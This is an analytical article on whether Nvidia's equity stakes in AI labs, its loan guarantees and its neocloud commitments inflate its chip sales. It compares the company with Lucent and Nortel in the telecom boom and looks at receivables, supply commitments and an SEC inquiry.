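An invented example shows how much it matters whether AI labs are likely to fail together. Suppose five labs each have a 9.6% chance of failing over the next few years. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more labs fail is 0.8%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI slump. Each lab has a 60% chance of failing in a slump and a 4% chance otherwise. Each lab's overall chance of failing is still 9.6%, but the chance that three or more fail rises to 6.9%, about nine times as high.

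Huang thinks the industry has become less dependent on one company. In results that Nvidia (2026) published in August, he said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", whereas now several are growing at once. Anthropic's sales support this view. But Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so it also finances some of the additional labs.

### Do most customers fund themselves?

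Nvidia's broadest defense is that the largest cloud companies and other creditworthy businesses pay for their own data centers and will continue to account for most of its sales. The latest sales figures support this, but less strongly than figures from a year ago would have.

In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data center products to "hyperscale" customers, the giant cloud and internet companies, according to secwatch.observer. It sold the other $47.5 billion to AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises. Sales to this second group had risen 195% in a year. Based on the published growth rates, the group's share of data center revenue rose from about 31% to 44%, and it accounted for more than half of the growth in that revenue.

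Nvidia concentrates its financial help in that group, which includes the "neoclouds", companies that buy GPUs and rent them out. The group also includes many businesses that need no help, so 44% is far too high an estimate of the share of sales that depend on Nvidia's help. But some sales to hyperscalers depend indirectly on the AI labs. Microsoft and Oracle buy chips partly to serve OpenAI, which accounted for roughly half of each company's contracted sales last winter. Both companies can certainly pay Nvidia, but they might not keep ordering chips if OpenAI stopped paying them.

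Nvidia has also announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise over $500 billion from third parties, subject to definitive agreements. If these firms examine each borrower and then risk their clients' money, that would be good evidence of real demand.

Their judgment is worth less if they can pass the risk on. When loans are packaged and sold to investors, a securitization rule makes sponsors keep part of the risk. Hong notes that in July 2026 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that the rule doesn't cover certain data center debt. Without the rule, sponsors have less reason to turn down a bad loan.

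### What Nvidia has at stake

Nvidia's spending on other companies' shares has grown far faster than its sales. In the six months to July 2025, it spent $1.2 billion, or 1.4% of its revenue. In the same months of 2026, it spent $42.4 billion, or 24%, according to its quarterly report. For the fiscal year in between, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) gives a total that probably includes ordinary bonds bought with spare cash. A safer figure is the $17.5 billion that Nvidia put into private companies and funds, which was 8% of that year's revenue of $215.9 billion.

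The table sets its main holdings and promises against the latest quarter, in which Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion:

| | Amount | Share of one quarter's revenue | Share of one quarter's operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Listed shares (July)** | $42.8 billion | 37% | 55% |
| **Private company shares and funds (July)** | $51.2 billion | 44% | 66% |
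| **Promised investments (July)** | $25 billion | 22% | 32% |
| **Guarantees, at most (October)** | $118 billion | 102% | 152% |
| **Commitments to neoclouds (October)** | $32 billion | 28% | 41% |

The five amounts total $269 billion, about three and a half quarters of operating profit. Nvidia could lose at most that much, and the total overstates the money tied up in customers. Nvidia's largest listed holding at the end of June was $30 billion of Intel shares, which it had bought for $5 billion. Since March it has also put at least $6.5 billion into makers of optical equipment, which are more like suppliers than customers. CoreWeave and Nebius, two neoclouds that do buy its chips, received $2 billion each in early 2026.

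The most relevant figure for the charge is the "nearly $50 billion" that Kress said Nvidia had put into AI labs, as Dina reported. Nvidia's revenue in the nine months to July was $246 billion. If the labs had received all the money in that period and spent all of it on Nvidia's chips, that money would have funded about a fifth of Nvidia's sales. The real share must be lower, because the labs have other expenses and Nvidia probably hadn't paid OpenAI in full by then.

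Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds fell from $36 billion to $32 billion between July and October, according to *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'…"실제 수요·자금력 따질 것"* (박, 2026), a Korean report on the November earnings call. Nvidia has promised to buy computing capacity from at least one neocloud, CoreWeave. This deal is circular, since Nvidia sells the chips and then pays to use them. But Nvidia said it can reduce or cancel some of its commitments, and that they take effect only once a neocloud has financed its equipment and is running its data center.

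Nvidia had also promised its own suppliers $390 billion, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier. The guarantees and the neocloud commitments bring the total to $540 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). The supplier commitments are not customer financing, but they would make a slump worse, because Nvidia would be paying for parts it no longer needed while also paying out on its guarantees.

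The investments have also increased Nvidia's reported profits. In the six months to July it recorded $23.7 billion of gains on shares, about 17% of its pre-tax profit. These gains do not affect revenue or operating profit, so operating profit is the better measure of how its chip business is doing.

### Lucent and Nortel

Critics often compare Nvidia with Lucent and Nortel, which made telephone and internet equipment during the boom of the late 1990s. Both lent money to young telecom companies that were building networks faster than they found customers. When investors stopped funding those companies in 2000 and 2001, many went bankrupt, and the equipment makers lost the loans and future orders.

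| | Lucent, fiscal 2000 | Nortel, 2000 | Nvidia, year to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Revenue** | $33.8 billion | $30.3 billion | $362 billion |
| **Customer financing** | $8.1 billion of promised loans and guarantees | About $3.1 billion | About $200 billion: stakes in AI labs, guarantees and neocloud commitments |
| **As a share of revenue** | 24% | 10% | 55% |
| **Net result** | $1.2 billion profit | Loss | $226 billion profit |

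Nvidia's financing is more than twice as large relative to sales as Lucent's was. The Ohio guarantee accounts for over half of Nvidia's total and has not yet taken effect. Without the guarantee, its financing is about 26% of sales, close to Lucent's level.

Nvidia has promised or invested less than one year's profit, while Lucent had promised its customers the equivalent of nearly seven years of its own. Lucent's operations also produced very little cash, so it had almost nothing to cover its losses with. It set aside roughly $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans in fiscal 2001 and 2002, its revenue fell by more than half, and its shares dropped below $1. Nortel's revenue fell from $30.3 billion to $10.6 billion in two years, and it went bankrupt in 2009 after an accounting scandal.

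Nvidia could survive losses that would have put Lucent out of business, but its profits and its risks come from the same boom. If its annual profit halved in the year the guarantees fell due, Nvidia would have less money to cover them than its current profit suggests.

Lucent and Nortel mostly made loans, whereas Nvidia has mostly given guarantees and bought shares, which could become very valuable. Much of the fiber that telecom companies laid in the 1990s also sat unused for years, while AI companies have been short of processors. But unused fiber kept its value for later owners much better than a five-year-old GPU is likely to.

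In 1998, Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of purchases by one customer, Winstar, which went bankrupt in April 2001. A bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pushed Winstar into buying equipment it did not need, often near the end of a quarter, to raise Lucent's reported sales. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2009. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has done anything like this with OpenAI.

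### Telling sound finance from inflated demand

The Winstar case suggests checking whether customers switch on the chips soon after they buy them. A company that orders for its supplier's benefit ends up with equipment in storage. For some of its commitments, Nvidia guards against this by requiring neoclouds to be running their data centers. Nvidia could also help by publishing how much of the equipment it finances is in use.

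Slow payment is another warning sign, and Nvidia's figures are less reassuring here. At the end of July its customers owed it $63.1 billion, up from $38.5 billion in January. That was about 60 days of sales, compared with roughly 51 in January and 45 in April. The rise in the amount customers owed is the main reason Nvidia's operating cash flow fell from $50.3 billion in the April quarter to $24.1 billion in the July quarter, even though revenue grew. The amount customers owed Lucent also grew faster than its sales before it collapsed. But one quarter is too little evidence to judge by, and Nvidia may simply have shipped more late in the quarter or given longer terms to customers who can easily pay.

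The Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating Nvidia's accounting, but the investigation does not yet show whether Nvidia is paying for its own sales. Reuters could not establish which accounting issues were involved, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia's Accounting Practices Now Being Investigated by America's SEC* (2026). The inquiry could concern how Nvidia reports sales by country, which is unrelated to financing customers. It is at an early stage and may end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*.

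During a shortage, Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, so investing in OpenAI changes who gets the chips more than how many Nvidia sells. This is probably the best argument against the charge that Nvidia was paying for its own sales in 2025 and 2026. The argument will weaken as supply catches up with demand, and Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments suggest that it expects to make many more chips.

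The most important test is whether the customers' own sales eventually cover their costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, equal to a quarter of Nvidia's data center revenue for roughly the same period. The two figures don't have to match, because Nvidia has many other customers and chips earn money for years. But the labs' revenue has to keep growing quickly for the chips to pay off, and OpenAI's was flat in October and November.

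Nvidia is cutting back its customer financing, which may soon test how much its sales depend on that financing. It confirmed on 27 August that it had paused parts of a program that helps AI clouds afford its chips, according to Insider Monkey's *Nvidia (NVDA) Pulls Back A Financing Program Right After Blowout Earnings*. Huang had already begun to reduce customer financing before resigning in November, as Dina (2026) reported in *‘I don’t even need you guys’*, citing The Wall Street Journal. Kress kept to that policy as interim chief executive, but Huang has since returned, and it is not clear how strictly he will apply it.

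If sales hold up with less financing, it will be hard to argue that Nvidia is paying for its own sales. Its revenue grew 20% in the October quarter, but customers had ordered many of those systems long before the August pause. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, up 12%, but that quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise only about 4%. Growth may not slow that much, since Nvidia beat its last forecast by 7%. Any effect of tighter financing would probably not appear until well into 2027.
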